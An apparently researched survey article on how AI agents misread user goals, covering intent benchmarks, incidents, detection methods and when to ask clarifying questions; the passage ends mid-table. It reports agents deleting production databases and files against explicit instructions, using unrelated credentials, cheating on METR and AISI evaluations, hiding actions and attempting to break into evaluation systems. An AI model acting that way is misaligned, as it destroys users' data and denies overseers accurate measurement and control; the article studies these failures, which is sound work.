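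Allowing questions helped with operating systems and databases. DeepSeek-v3.2's score with faulty details rose from 46.3% to 68.7%, still well below its original score. With online services, questions generally made results worse. Some agents stopped following the services' strict format once they started a conversation, and others gave up when they met technical errors. The paper reports two different scores for GPT-5.2 without questions under the same fault, 46.3% and 22.0%, so its results are less certain than the others.

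Bao and colleagues also measured how often agents with risky tools avoided using them before resolving the fault in the request with the user. On the operating-system and database tasks, agents did so about 60% of the time when the goal was unclear, but only about 29% of the time when the request contained a false assumption or faulty details. This measure may overstate the danger, because agents get no credit for resolving the fault by inspecting the system themselves.

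### Can models at least name the intent?

In all these tests, an agent could fail because it misunderstood the request or because it acted badly on a correct understanding. *IntentGrasp* (Yin, Li and Carenini, 2026) tests understanding without requiring action, using multiple-choice questions adapted from 49 existing datasets. Each question is about what a speaker or writer intended and has up to ten options. The datasets range from banking queries to propaganda, and one is about why a scientific paper cites another.

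None of the 20 models Yin and colleagues tested, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, reached 60% on the main set of 12,909 questions. On the Gem Set, a harder set of 470 questions, Gemini scored 21.5%, Claude 16.6% and GPT-5.4 11.7%. Random guessing would score 15.2%, and Yin and colleagues estimate that people would score 81.1%.

Frontier models score close to chance on the Gem Set, but it contains only questions that every open-weight model in the study got wrong on its first attempt. That selection makes low scores inevitable for those models, and the proprietary models probably make many of the same mistakes.

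Selecting questions this way also makes any errors in the answer key a larger share of the test. Suppose 5% of the answers in the key are wrong, and a model gets 90% of the other questions right. It is marked wrong on that 5% and on another 9.5% through its own mistakes, so about a third of its apparent failures come from errors in the key. Keeping only the questions that several models fail could raise that share further.

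The human figure isn't directly comparable either, because Yin and colleagues estimated it from human scores and agreement reported for the original datasets. On the main set, models scored less than 60% and people about 81%, which is better evidence that models do worse than people at this task. But much of the material in that set has little to do with instructions, so a model that misjudges why someone cited a paper might still understand which branch a user wants deleted.

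All these benchmarks date from July 2026 or earlier, so they don't cover the strongest models of late 2026.

### PocketOS and other incidents

The best-known case from real use happened in April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. Chandler (2026) reported in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* that an agent in the code editor Cursor, running on Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a separate copy used for testing. It tried to fix a credential mismatch by deleting a storage volume, which destroyed the production database. According to a report collected by the AI Incident Database (2026), the deletion also removed the volume's backups, and the agent had used an access token from a file unrelated to its task.

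Some PocketOS customers lost access to reservations and customer records. Railway, which hosted the data, later recovered it, according to VPN Central's *Claude-powered Cursor agent deleted PocketOS production database in 9 seconds*.

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* treats this as a case of underspecification, because the user meant the work to stay in staging and the instruction didn't enforce that limit. That explains part of what happened, since the agent might have checked before deleting another volume if the instruction had named the only one it could touch.

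But Chandler reports that the agent also had explicit instructions not to run destructive or irreversible commands unless asked. Nobody had asked for a deletion, so no reasonable reading of the task included one. The agent later wrote that it had guessed instead of verifying and had not understood the command. Such explanations are weak evidence of what caused the behaviour, since a model can produce a plausible one after the fact. If this explanation is accurate, though, the agent was mostly uncertain about what its own command would do, and much less about what the user wanted.

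The damage also depended on a token with broad powers, an interface that allowed the deletion without human approval, and backups stored with the data. Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, blamed the suppliers, but many people online blamed him, as Baba Aissa (2026) described in *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* ("It's entirely this guy's fault").

In other incidents, agents similarly mistook one object for another. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), reported that Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test one and that backups restored only part of the data. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup* describes the model mistaking a developer's home directory for a temporary backup. These agents may have understood the task but misidentified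 the object, and a clearer statement of the goal would not necessarily have prevented that.

Ambiguity explains even less in a case from September 2026, when Claude Code deleted about 48,000 working files, as Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *'I broke something'*. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), the developer had told the agent to copy some files, repair and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. The test folder contained 614 entries that looked like folders but were pointers to the originals. The instruction was clear, but when the agent cleaned up, it followed the pointers and deleted the originals.

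Crane's own account, saved on Readwise, also mentions several people on Cursor's forum who reported destructive operations despite explicit instructions. It describes another user who asked Cursor to find duplicate articles and watched it delete their dissertation and operating system. Crane collected these cases to support a complaint against Cursor, so they aren't a representative sample.

We can't calculate a rate from incidents like these, and they probably give a distorted picture of goal misidentification. Lost databases make the news whether or not the request was ambiguous, but a misreading that wastes ten minutes of someone's time almost never does, even if it happens every day.

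### The case for a "genie coefficient"

In *Why AI Needs a "Genie Coefficient"*, Schneier and Raghavan (2026) argue that researchers should measure how far an agent's behaviour departs from what a reasonable person would take a request to mean. They point out that people can't fix the problem by writing better requests, because nobody can list every exception in advance. For example, someone who asks a friend for coffee doesn't have to rule out a bag of raw beans.

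Agents can fail in at least two ways. An agent can follow the literal instruction without doing what the user meant, for instance by buying a coffee plantation. Or it can achieve exactly what the user wanted in an unacceptable way, such as booking a sold-out flight by breaking into the airline's database. UnderSpecBench similarly distinguishes acting on the wrong target from exceeding the scope.

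Schneier and Raghavan describe how a benchmark should work, though they don't give a formula. It should offer tempting shortcuts that a reasonable person would reject, include some tasks that nobody can complete honestly, and repeat the same request in contexts that call for different actions. It should test each model in several harnesses, since the harness determines what the agent can do. It should weight failures by the harm they would cause. It should also penalise unhelpful behaviour, because an agent could otherwise get a perfect score by refusing every request or asking endless questions.

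At least one paper had already tried to measure this when Schneier and Raghavan claimed that no major benchmark does. *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (Kunievsky, 2025) proposed comparing how much a model's output changes when the user's intent changes with how much it changes when only the wording does. In tests of five Llama and Gemma models, intent usually explained a larger share of the variation in output for larger models than for smaller ones, although the gains were often modest. The method measures consistency, so a model that misread every version of a request in the same way could still score well. It also covers only what models write, whereas Schneier and Raghavan are mainly concerned with what agents do.

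EHO Musings' *The Genie Problem* (2026) objects that people have been trying to measure intent since ChatGPT appeared, and that the real problem is giving agents too much authority without watching how they use it. Both essays discuss a case in which the programmer Simon Willison asked Anthropic's Fable to track down a stray scroll bar. The agent opened browsers, wrote its own screenshot tool, set up a local web server and found the bug. To Schneier and Raghavan, this shows how far an agent may go beyond a request. EHO Musings asks why the agent had permission to do these things, and recommends having it identify the cause and propose the smallest reasonable fix for a person to approve. On this view, a useful benchmark would count how often an agent takes on consequential authority without seeking approval.

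PocketOS supports the objection, since a token with narrower powers would have prevented the deletion however badly the agent reasoned. But limits on authority don't help much when the agent has to choose among things it is allowed to change. A programmer who wants an agent to delete an old branch has to give it permission to delete branches, and that permission usually covers the wrong branch too. Human approval can catch this kind of mistake if the person reads the proposal closely enough to notice the wrong name. EHO Musings also acknowledges that separating harmless decisions from those that need approval is hard, and doing so takes some of the same judgement about what people want.

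## How can a misread goal be detected?

People can't check everything an agent proposes, so it helps to know which requests the agent is likely to have misread. Before the agent acts, the main clue is how unsure it is about the task. Entropy measures this:

H(task | context) = − the sum of P(task | context) × log₂ P(task | context) over all candidate tasks

Entropy is zero when one task has all the probability and highest when every task is equally likely. For the three branches, with posteriors of 0.74, 0.22 and 0.04, it is 0.99 bits, out of a maximum of about 1.6. An even split between two branches has almost the same entropy, 1 bit, but the best guess would be wrong half the time instead of 26% of the time. Entropy is a useful warning sign, but the decision to act also depends on the individual probabilities and on how bad a mistake would be.

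*Sensitivity Uncertainty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) defines a request's ambiguity as the entropy over its interpretations, and calls it "ambiguity collapse" when this entropy is high but the entropy of the model's output is low. The model then behaves as if the request had only one meaning. This behavior isn't always a fault. CLIPS could be confident about which door to unlock while uncertain which gem the person wanted, because that door led to both possible gems.

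A language model doesn't print its posterior over tasks, so each method of detection needs a substitute for it.

### Sampling what the user might mean

The easiest indirect check for a misread goal is the probability the model assigns to its own answer. A low probability may mean that the request is unclear, but it may also mean that the model lacks the relevant knowledge, in which case asking the user to clarify won't help.

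Zhang and Choi (2023), in *Clarify When Necessary*, tried to separate uncertainty about what the user means from uncertainty about the answer, using a method called IntentSim. The model first writes a clarifying question. If a user asks how many Grammy Awards Whitney Houston has, the model might ask whether they mean awards won or nominations. It then plays the user and answers its own question ten times, with some randomness. A second model groups the answers that mean the same thing, and the share of answers in each group serves as the probability of that intent. If 80% of the answers are "won" and 20% are "nominated", the entropy, which measures uncertainty about the intent, is 0.72 bits. Whether the model knows how many awards Houston won doesn't affect this figure, because the method never samples that answer.

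Zhang and Choi compared four methods on six combinations of model and task, using GPT-3 and two Llama 2 chat models. The tasks were answering questions, translating, and judging whether one sentence follows from another. Each method's score is the chance that it ranks a request that would benefit from clarification above one that wouldn't, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Method | Range of scores | Best in |
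|---|---|---|
| IntentSim | 0.50–0.63 | 4 of 6 |
| Disagreement among sampled answers | 0.47–0.63 | 1 of 6 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.42–0.59 | 1 of 6 |
| Asking the model whether it needs a follow-up question | 0.37–0.55 | 0 of 6 |

IntentSim did best most often, but even its best score was not far above chance. When it could ask about only 10% of requests, it achieved between 6% and 24% of the improvement available from asking about all of them, compared with 10% for choosing requests at random. Zhang and Choi think ten samples give too coarse an estimate, since many requests get the same entropy. The models are also old, and a stronger one might simulate users' answers better.

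### Confident, consistent and wrong

A model can misread a request without showing any doubt. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) reports that measured uncertainty was lower on ambiguous questions that models answered than on questions they got wrong. The models could settle on an arbitrary interpretation and answer with apparent confidence. Token probabilities missed the ambiguity because a generic answer that suits several readings is very probable. Comparing sampled answers missed it because a model that chooses the same reading every time gives consistent answers.

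A wrong prior can make an agent confident in the wrong interpretation. Suppose an agent gives branch A a probability of 0.98 because it wrongly assumes that programmers only delete merged branches. If it samples ten interpretations, all ten will be A about 82% of the time, in which case the estimated entropy will be zero. Taking a thousand samples would measure the agent's belief more precisely but wouldn't reveal that the belief is wrong.

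*Why Don't You Know?* found that asking a model how confident it is worked better for some models, which suggests that capable models can recognise a gap in a question without being prompted to look for one. But an agent also has to use this information. The models Bila and colleagues tested lowered their confidence ratings for the unreliable speaker but did not direct their questions at her.

### A threshold with a guaranteed error rate

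Conformal prediction uses evidence from outside the model about what people turned out to mean in earlier cases. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) applies it to robots that plan with a language model. In one example, a robot hears "place the bowl in the microwave" when a plastic bowl and a metal bowl are on the counter. The language model proposes several next steps, the system adds "an option not listed here", and the model assigns each option a probability. The robot keeps every option whose probability is above a threshold. If only one is left, the robot acts on it. Otherwise, it asks the person to choose.

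The threshold comes from a calibration set, a collection of scenarios for which the researchers know the right option. For each one, they calculate:

score = 1 − the probability the model gave to the right option

With 400 scenarios and a target of 85%, the cutoff is the 341st lowest score, because 401 × 0.85 rounds up to 341. If that score is 0.8, the right option had a probability of at least 0.2 in at least 341 of the 400 scenarios, so the robot keeps every option with a probability of 0.2 or more. With the same threshold, the coding agent would keep both branch A (0.74) and branch B (0.22) and ask which one to delete.

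For a new scenario from the same source, the set of options will include the right one at least 85% of the time. This rate is an average over possible calibration sets as well as new scenarios, so a particular calibration set could fall short of it. Ren and colleagues therefore adjusted the threshold so that, with 99% probability, the calibration set they drew would meet the target.

The guarantee holds even when the model's probabilities are poor, which partly deals with the blind spot. If the model often gives the right option a probability of only 0.02, the threshold falls to about that level and the robot asks about almost everything. In a kitchen task, a robot using Google's PaLM-2L planned correctly 62% of the time without help. With the 85% target, it reached 87% by asking for help in 67% of scenarios. With GPT-3.5, which was biased towards options D and E, the robot needed help in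 86% of scenarios to reach the same 87%.

Meeting the guarantee can therefore require frequent human help. In a task that involved sorting several food items, the robot needed help in 92% of trials to meet a target of 75%. Ren and colleagues still report that their method needed 10–24% less help than the methods they compared it to. *CoFineLLM* (2025) describes using conformal prediction while fine-tuning the planner, so that fewer options pass the threshold.

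The guarantee is also only an average over all requests, so it can hold even if the robot gets every ambiguous request wrong. Suppose 90% of requests are clear and the robot gets them all right, while the other 10% are ambiguous and it confidently gets them all wrong. It succeeds 90% of the time, so it meets the 85% target without ever asking a question.

New requests also have to resemble the calibration set, which is a reasonable assumption for one robot in one kitchen but doubtful for a general assistant whose users bring new kinds of work every week. Someone has to label the calibration scenarios with the true intention, which took Ren and colleagues about four hours for 400 multi-step examples. The guarantee also depends on people answering the robot truthfully and on the robot being able to carry out whatever they choose.

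*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) drops the assumption that the robot can always do the task. The robot generates ten possible movements, predicts the outcome of each and describes the outcomes in words. A vision-language model then judges which description fits the request, with "none of the above" as an extra option. If one movement passes the threshold, the robot carries it out. If several options pass, it asks a question. If only "none of the above" passes, the robot probably lacks the skill, so it asks a person to correct its movements by hand.

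They found that the vision-language model was overconfident when they asked it for these probabilities directly, so they had it apply something like Bayes' rule first:

P(option | request) = the sum of P(option | intent) × P(intent | request) over the intents it can think of

In one request, a robot is asked to put a block in the hole on the user's "dominant-hand side". If all ten candidate movements use the right-hand hole, a model that only compares them will assign that hole almost all the probability. But if the model first assigns a probability of 0.1 to the user being left-handed, "none of the above" also gets about 0.1. Asking the model to reason step by step worked less well, because it treated nearly every request as ambiguous and the robot asked for clarification too often.

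On a physical robot that placed a cup in one of two bins, an earlier method without calibration improved success by 45 percentage points on clear requests but only 15 on ambiguous ones. Adding calibration and questions improved success on ambiguous requests by another 15 points, but that is only three more successes in 20 trials.

### Reading doubt from inside the network

A model's internal activity may contain signs of doubt that don't appear in its answers. In *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on three open-weight models with 7–8 billion parameters to distinguish questions with missing details, such as "Who was the president in 1989?", from versions that supplied them, such as the name of the country. The probes classified 91–97% of the test questions correctly. Much of the signal came from one neuron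 in each of two models and from three neurons in the third.

The researchers then changed the activity of these few neurons while the models read ambiguous questions that the models had previously answered directly. The models declined to answer or asked for clarification in 12–52% of cases. Changing the activity of the whole layer raised this to 54–93%.

This fits Su and Cardie's finding that models often recognise ambiguity when asked about it but answer anyway. But the evidence has weaknesses. The clear questions were rewrites with added details, so a probe might partly detect how much detail a question contains. Zhang and colleagues also calculated the change to the neurons using ambiguous questions that the models had already declined to answer, so the change may have made the models more inclined to decline without making them more aware of the ambiguity.

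*Structured but Silent* (2026) shows that probes can depend a good deal on surface wording. Its probes identify which capabilities a request calls for, not how ambiguous it is. On 220 requests with deliberately misleading wording, their accuracy for Llama 3.1 8B fell from 94% to 60%. A classifier that only counted words fell further, from 83% to 39%, so the probes had found something beyond the wording.

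Unlike sampling, a probe could flag a request as ambiguous even when the model gives the same answer every time, because the probe learns from labels that people supply. This can work only if the network represents the ambiguity, such as the possibility that "the old branch" means the legacy branch. Even then, the signal may have no effect on what the agent does. Activity inside the robot model π0.5 differed between negated and normal instructions, but the robot did the task in both cases.

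### Why the agent did the wrong thing

After an agent has acted, a bad result can have at least three explanations. The agent may have misread the goal. It may have understood the goal and knowingly done something else. Or it may have pursued the right goal without the skill to reach it. Simple tests give different results in each case, at least in principle:

| Test | Misread the goal | Knowingly departed from it | Lacked the skill |
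|---|---|---|---|
| Ask what the user wanted | Names the wrong goal | Names the right goal | Names the right goal |
| State the task clearly and run it again | Usually succeeds | May do the same thing again | Still fails |
| Examine the actions | Competent work on another task | Ways around a rule or check, perhaps hidden | Failed attempts at the right task |

Competent work on the wrong task, as in goal misgeneralisation, makes a lack of skill unlikely but doesn't show what the agent understood.

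Restating the task is the most informative of these tests because it changes only the wording. UnderSpecBench includes this comparison. Agents that acted seldom chose a wrong target when the instruction named it clearly, but usually did when the instruction was vaguest. Most of those errors must therefore come from the vague wording rather than poor tool use.

Rewriting the instruction is a harder test to interpret when an agent breaks a rule, because a clearer instruction can also make the agent less willing to break it. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates frontier models, believes that a task's exact wording can affect how often models cheat. If an agent stops cheating after someone rewrites the instruction, it may have misunderstood the old version, or it may have understood both and taken only the new one seriously.

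If evaluators ask an agent what the user wanted after it has done something wrong, it may give a plausible excuse. They can instead ask a fresh copy of the model that sees the same context but hasn't acted yet. A correct answer shows that the model can work out the goal, although the copy that acted may not have done so.

### Knowing departures

METR reported in 2025 that models had exploited flaws in how it scored their work, even though they answered, when asked, that the user would not want this. Such a model has inferred the goal correctly but fails to act on it.

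Newer models still behave this way. In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had tested with the same basic harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In another, it included exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests.

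The cheating made the model's ability very hard to measure. METR estimates how long the tasks that a model completes half the time would take a human. The estimate was about 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. METR doesn't consider either figure a robust measurement.

METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. A model might mistake a bug nobody mentioned for a legitimate shortcut, but it has less excuse for using a forbidden strategy. The cheating rate can therefore include cases where the model didn't knowingly depart from the intended task.

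The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes cybersecurity tests in which models had to find a hidden string of characters without leaving the defined scope or breaking the rules. A language-model monitor read the records of each run. Every model tried to cheat at least some of the time, for instance by searching the internet for solutions or attacking systems that weren't the target. More capable models didn't consistently cheat more or less.

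When AISI asked the models about these attempts, the models called them wrong less than half the time. Some admitted the action but said it was allowed, which AISI says may reflect a genuine misunderstanding. It may also be an excuse, and the answer alone isn't enough to tell which.

Written reasoning is better evidence when it exists. In some runs, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then did it anyway, which is about the clearest sign an evaluator can get that it knowingly departed from the intended task. But the models often wrote nothing about the action. Claude Opus 4.7, which decides how much to reason, rarely wrote any reasoning for the step in question. The absence of written reasoning doesn't show that the model was unaware of the rule.

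Concealment is another sign, since an agent that believes it is doing what the user wants has little reason to hide what it is doing. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents acted clearly against the user's intention. In 25 of them, the agent went beyond its scope and did something deceptive, and in five it took steps that could have fooled the user even on a closer look. These cases can't show how common the problem is, because METR picked 18 of them from its own tests for being interesting and took most of the others from developers' published reports, which often give few details.

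### Different causes, different remedies

If an agent has misread a request, it needs better information, such as a clearer instruction or the answer to a question. If it understood the request but knowingly departed from it, a clarifying question would be pointless. Repeating the request may help a little, if wording affects the agent's willingness to cheat, but narrower permissions, monitoring or different training are more likely to help. If the agent lacks the skill, the remedy is a more capable model, or an agent that admits it can't do the job.

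The causes can also combine. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) reports that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their scope to finish, or to appear to finish. In one of AISI's tests, a configuration error made the task impossible. The model kept trying to cheat, and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. A clearer description of the goal would not have helped, because the model had no legitimate way to succeed. Permission to report that the task was impossible might have helped.

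An evaluator who sees only the final output could mistake many of these cases for misunderstandings, but a record of the agent's actions makes the distinction easier. None of the agents in METR's 44 incidents effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every incident.

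## When should an agent ask, and what should it ask?

An agent that knows it may have misread a request can ask the user what they meant. But each question takes the user's time, so the agent should ask only when the answer is likely to be worth more than that time.

### When a question is worth its cost

Suppose the agent's best guess is right with probability p. Acting on a right guess gains G, and acting on a wrong one loses L. A question costs c and always gets an answer that settles the matter. On average, the two options are worth:

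Act now: pG − (1 − p)L

Ask first: G − c

Acting without asking is therefore better only if:

(1 − p)(G + L) < c

The left side is the probability of a mistake times how much worse a mistake is than the right action, counting both the loss and the missed gain.

In the branch example, p is 0.74. Let G be 10 and c be 5. If deleting the wrong branch loses 50, the left side is 0.26 × 60 = 15.6, which is more than 5, so the agent should ask. If a wrong deletion loses only 5, the agent is just as unsure, but the left side is 0.26 × 15 = 3.9, so it should go ahead.

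By the same rule, an agent should ask when its confidence is below 1 − c ÷ (G + L). This threshold is 92% when the loss is 50 and 67% when it is 5, so an agent that always asks below 80% would guess too often at the higher loss and ask too often at the lower one. The agents in UnderSpecBench barely adjusted for the size of the loss.

The agent can also do nothing, which is worth 0 here. Suppose the programmer is in a meeting and the penalty for asking a question is 12. Asking is then worth −2, and deleting A is worth −5.6 when the loss is 50, so the agent should leave all the branches alone until the programmer is free.

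Many questions only narrow the possibilities. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, use a more general formula from decision theory that covers these too:

value of a question = the sum of P(answer) × V(after that answer) over all possible answers − V(now)

V is the expected result of the best action the agent could take with its current beliefs. The agent asks the question whose value most exceeds the burden of asking it, and stops when no question is worth that burden. A question that resolves the ambiguity has a value of (1 − p)(G + L), as before.

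Dong and colleagues had language models estimate the probabilities in this formula, including how likely a user was to give each possible answer to a question. They tested GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping. In 18 of 20 conditions, the method matched or beat the best simpler strategy, even though the researchers had tuned the simpler strategies for each condition.

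One series of tests with Gemini shows why such tuning is awkward. With a penalty of 0.01 points per question, the best simple strategy was to ask until the model was 90% confident. At a penalty of 0.05 it was to ask five questions, and at 0.20 it was to ask none. At the highest penalty, the value-based method scored −0.96 on average, compared with 0 for asking none, probably because it overestimated how much its questions would help.

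### Choosing the question

The table compares three questions the agent could ask about the branches when a wrong deletion loses 50. The middle column shows each question's expected information gain, which is the expected reduction in entropy.

| Question | Uncertainty removed | Value before cost |
|---|---|---|
| Which branch do you mean? | 0.99 bits | 15.6 |
| Do you mean the merged one? | 0.83 bits | 13.2 |
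| Is the branch still in use? | 0.24 bits | 2.4 |

If the programmer says they don't mean the merged branch, the agent still has to guess between B and C. But a yes-or-no question is easier to answer than an open one. If we subtract 2 for the effort of answering the yes-or-no question and 5 for the open question, the yes-or-no question has the higher net value, 11.2 compared with 10.6. The third question isn't worth asking if answering it takes 5.

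Here, reducing uncertainty and reducing losses give the same ranking, but they don't always. If CLIPS had asked whether the person wanted the blue or the green gem, the answer could have removed one bit of uncertainty without changing which door to unlock.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents REVOIR, a method that chooses questions by their expected effect on the result. A language model proposes what the user might want, simulates answers to possible questions and scores the actions that would follow. On household tasks with unstated preferences, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of simulated users' preferences. A model fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. REVOIR also did about 6 points better than a strategy of always asking.

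People sometimes discover their own preferences only when asked about them. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) introduced generative active task elicitation (GATE), in which a model interviews the user before doing the task. The aim is to minimise a weighted sum of the user's effort and the disagreement between the model's later decisions and the user's own. The model can ask open questions, ask yes-or-no questions or invent borderline cases for the user to judge.

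Li and colleagues tested GATE and several alternatives with 388 people on three tasks: recommending articles, judging when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, and deciding which email addresses a website should accept. After up to five minutes of questions, GPT-4 predicted each person's decisions on new cases. Yes-or-no questions led to better predictions than a paragraph written by the user in all three domains, though the difference was not always statistically significant. One participant had written that an email address should end in .com or .co.uk, then accepted one ending in .edu. People generally found answering questions no more demanding than writing the paragraph.

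In GATE, Li and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to ask questions that were informative and easy to answer, without calculating the value of each question. This worked reasonably well for broad preferences. It's harder to judge whether a model has found the best question when many would be useful.

*QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) tests whether a model can pick the right question from a list when a problem lacks exactly one necessary fact. For example, Janet had some eggs and ate one, and the model has to work out how many are left. The right question is how many she had at the start. Formally, a right question asks for a value that the model can't derive from the problem and that would be enough to solve it.

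The best models of 2024 and early 2025 picked a right question for over 90% of the school maths problems, but for only about half of the logic puzzles and half of the block-stacking problems. Being able to solve a problem didn't guarantee that a model could pick a right question. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking could solve at least one completed version of every logic puzzle, yet it picked a right question for only 37.4% of the incomplete ones, compared with 99.8% for a simple search program.

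Newer models still have trouble finding the facts that matter. Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, tested four of them, including GPT-6.1 Sol, on 43 planning tasks such as routing vehicles and scheduling staff. A simulated operator knew several facts that were missing from the agent's records. For each fact, a solver computed the regret of not knowing it:

regret = the minimum over all plans of max(loss if the fact is false, loss if the fact is true)

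The regret is the loss that even the safest plan risks. If one plan is best whatever the answer, the regret is zero and the agent doesn't need to ask. In a task about blending sweets, the true price of maltose changed the best recipe, but the true price of glucose syrup only lowered the profit, so the agent had no need to ask about glucose syrup.

Tang and colleagues paired many of the useful facts with similar-sounding useless ones. In one task, it mattered that vehicle 1 had to be back by 10:00, but not that vehicle 2 had to be back by 10:40. The three models that regularly asked questions uncovered 39–52% of the useful facts and 32–41% of the useless ones. On the larger tasks, this small preference for useful facts disappeared. GPT-6.1 Sol asked roughly 11 questions per task on most of these and still learned only 37% of the useful facts.

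The first plan was impossible to carry out in 58–98% of tasks, depending on the model, compared with 5–28% when the models had all the facts from the start. These figures may exaggerate the problem, because the operator answered only questions about specific objects. An agent that asked whether there were other constraints learned nothing, although a real dispatcher might well have mentioned the 10:00 deadline.

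### How much questions recover

In *LHAW*, Pu and colleagues studied the questions agents ask during long jobs, which may take dozens or hundreds of actions. Each question interrupts someone doing other work. They removed information from tasks in three existing benchmarks. MCP-Atlas tests the use of tools from many services, TheAgentCompany simulates office work at a software company, and SWE-Bench Pro requires repairs to real code.

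A language model first divided each task description into pieces of information about the goal, the constraints, the inputs or the context. It scored each piece 0, 0.5 or 1 for how critical it was and for how easily an agent could guess it. The priority for removal was:

priority = criticality × (1 − guessability)

The required name of an output file, for example, is critical and impossible to guess, so its priority is 1. An input file that the agent could find by listing a folder gets 0.5.

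The model then rewrote the description with one or two pieces missing. In one office task, the agent had to calculate each employee's total earnings from an attendance file and a list of salary rates. The altered version still named both files but left out what to calculate.

Pu and colleagues deleted information in the final benchmark, but they also tried replacing it with vague phrases such as "the file". In a test on office tasks, Gemini 3 Flash succeeded on 19.2% of the vague versions and 29.6% of the versions with deletions. They suggest that agents notice a deletion more easily than a vague phrase.

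They next ran agents several times on each altered task and classified it by the results:

- **Outcome-critical:** every attempt failed.
- **Divergent:** at least one attempt succeeded, but the attempts ended differently.
- **Benign:** the agent reliably succeeded without the missing information.

Deleting a detail from a request sometimes just creates a different task. If someone removes the age range from a request to find users aged 18 to 34, an agent that lists all users has fulfilled the new request. Pu and colleagues used a language model to identify such cases and discarded them. The final benchmark has 285 altered tasks, of which 121 are outcome-critical, 94 divergent and 70 benign.

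The table shows the results on MCP-Atlas. A task counts as a success if at least one of three attempts succeeded. The last column is the gain from asking, in percentage points, divided by the total number of questions.

| Model | Full information | Missing information | With questions | Runs with a question | Gain per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | 73% | 0.15 |
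| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 46% | 72% | 63% | 0.16 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 97% | 0.07 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 39% | 71% | 73% | 0.17 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44% | 65% | 50% | 0.15 |

The drop from 100% to 47% doesn't measure how much ordinary omissions hurt performance. Pu and colleagues used only tasks that Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 had each completed at least once, so these models were guaranteed to score 100% with full information. They also made half of the altered tasks outcome-critical.

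The recovery is more informative because it is measured on the same altered tasks, with and without questions. Most of it came from the outcome-critical tasks, where Opus 4.5's score rose from 14% to 70%. But the conditions favoured asking. The researchers warned agents in the prompt that critical information might be missing and told them to ask for it, and the simulated user always knew what had been removed.

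Questions helped less on the other two benchmarks. Average success on TheAgentCompany rose from 30% to 37%, compared with 66% for the original tasks. On SWE-Bench Pro it rose from 73% to 79%, compared with 91%. Almost all the gain on SWE-Bench Pro came from GPT-5.2, which asked in 81% of runs and improved from 69% to 91%. The other three models asked in at most 12% of runs and gained 4 points or less.

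Measured by gain per question, GPT-5.2 looks wasteful on MCP-Atlas, where it asked more than twice as many questions as Sonnet 4.5 for the same 32-point gain, but its readiness to ask helped on SWE-Bench Pro. This measure favours models that ask only when the need is obvious. Under the rule for asking, an agent should keep asking as long as the benefit of the next question outweighs its burden, so the gain from additional questions matters more than the average gain per question.

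An experiment by Pu and colleagues allows a rough estimate of how much additional questions help. They told Sonnet 4.5 that the user was either a supervisor waiting to answer its questions or a busy executive whom it should interrupt only to prevent a factual failure. Across 300 runs, it asked the supervisor 266 questions and the executive 124. Asking the supervisor raised the average share of each task completed by 25.6 percentage points, and asking the executive raised it by 16.7. The 142 extra questions to the supervisor therefore added 8.9 points, or about 0.06 per question, compared with 0.13 per question to the executive.

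Sonnet 4.5 also asked more often when it needed the answer more. It asked about once per run when the task was outcome-critical and the user was the supervisor, but only 0.22 times per run when the task was benign and the user was the executive. The instructions told it fairly directly when to interrupt, so this doesn't show that it would judge on its own whether a question was worth the interruption.

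Pu and colleagues used a language model to judge the agents' questions. Among runs in which the agent asked questions, the judge found poorly worded ones in 45% of Gemini 3 Flash's runs and 97% of GPT-5.2's, mostly because the agents had combined several questions in one message. Combining questions is sometimes reasonable, since one message with two questions may bother a busy person less than two interruptions. More seriously, 35–47% of the runs included questions about the wrong thing. The judge also found unnecessary questions in 38% of GPT-5.2's runs, but only 8% of Gemini 3 Flash's.

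Some agents asked questions but still asked too little. On average, the judge found this problem in 26% of all runs in which the agent asked questions, and in 48% of such runs that failed.

### When it is too late to ask

Pu and colleagues suggest that answers don't restore full performance because missing information can cause further failures once the work has begun. If so, an early answer should help more than a late one. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues tested this on 84 of the LHAW tasks in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (May 2026).

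The researchers prevented the agents from asking and supplied the missing information themselves, in a message that read like an afterthought from the user. The message arrived after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the actions the same model usually needed with full information. For comparison, they also ran each task with full information from the start, and again without ever sending the missing information. The study used four models and more than 6,000 runs.

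The table gives the share of cases in which at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Benchmark and missing information | From the start | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
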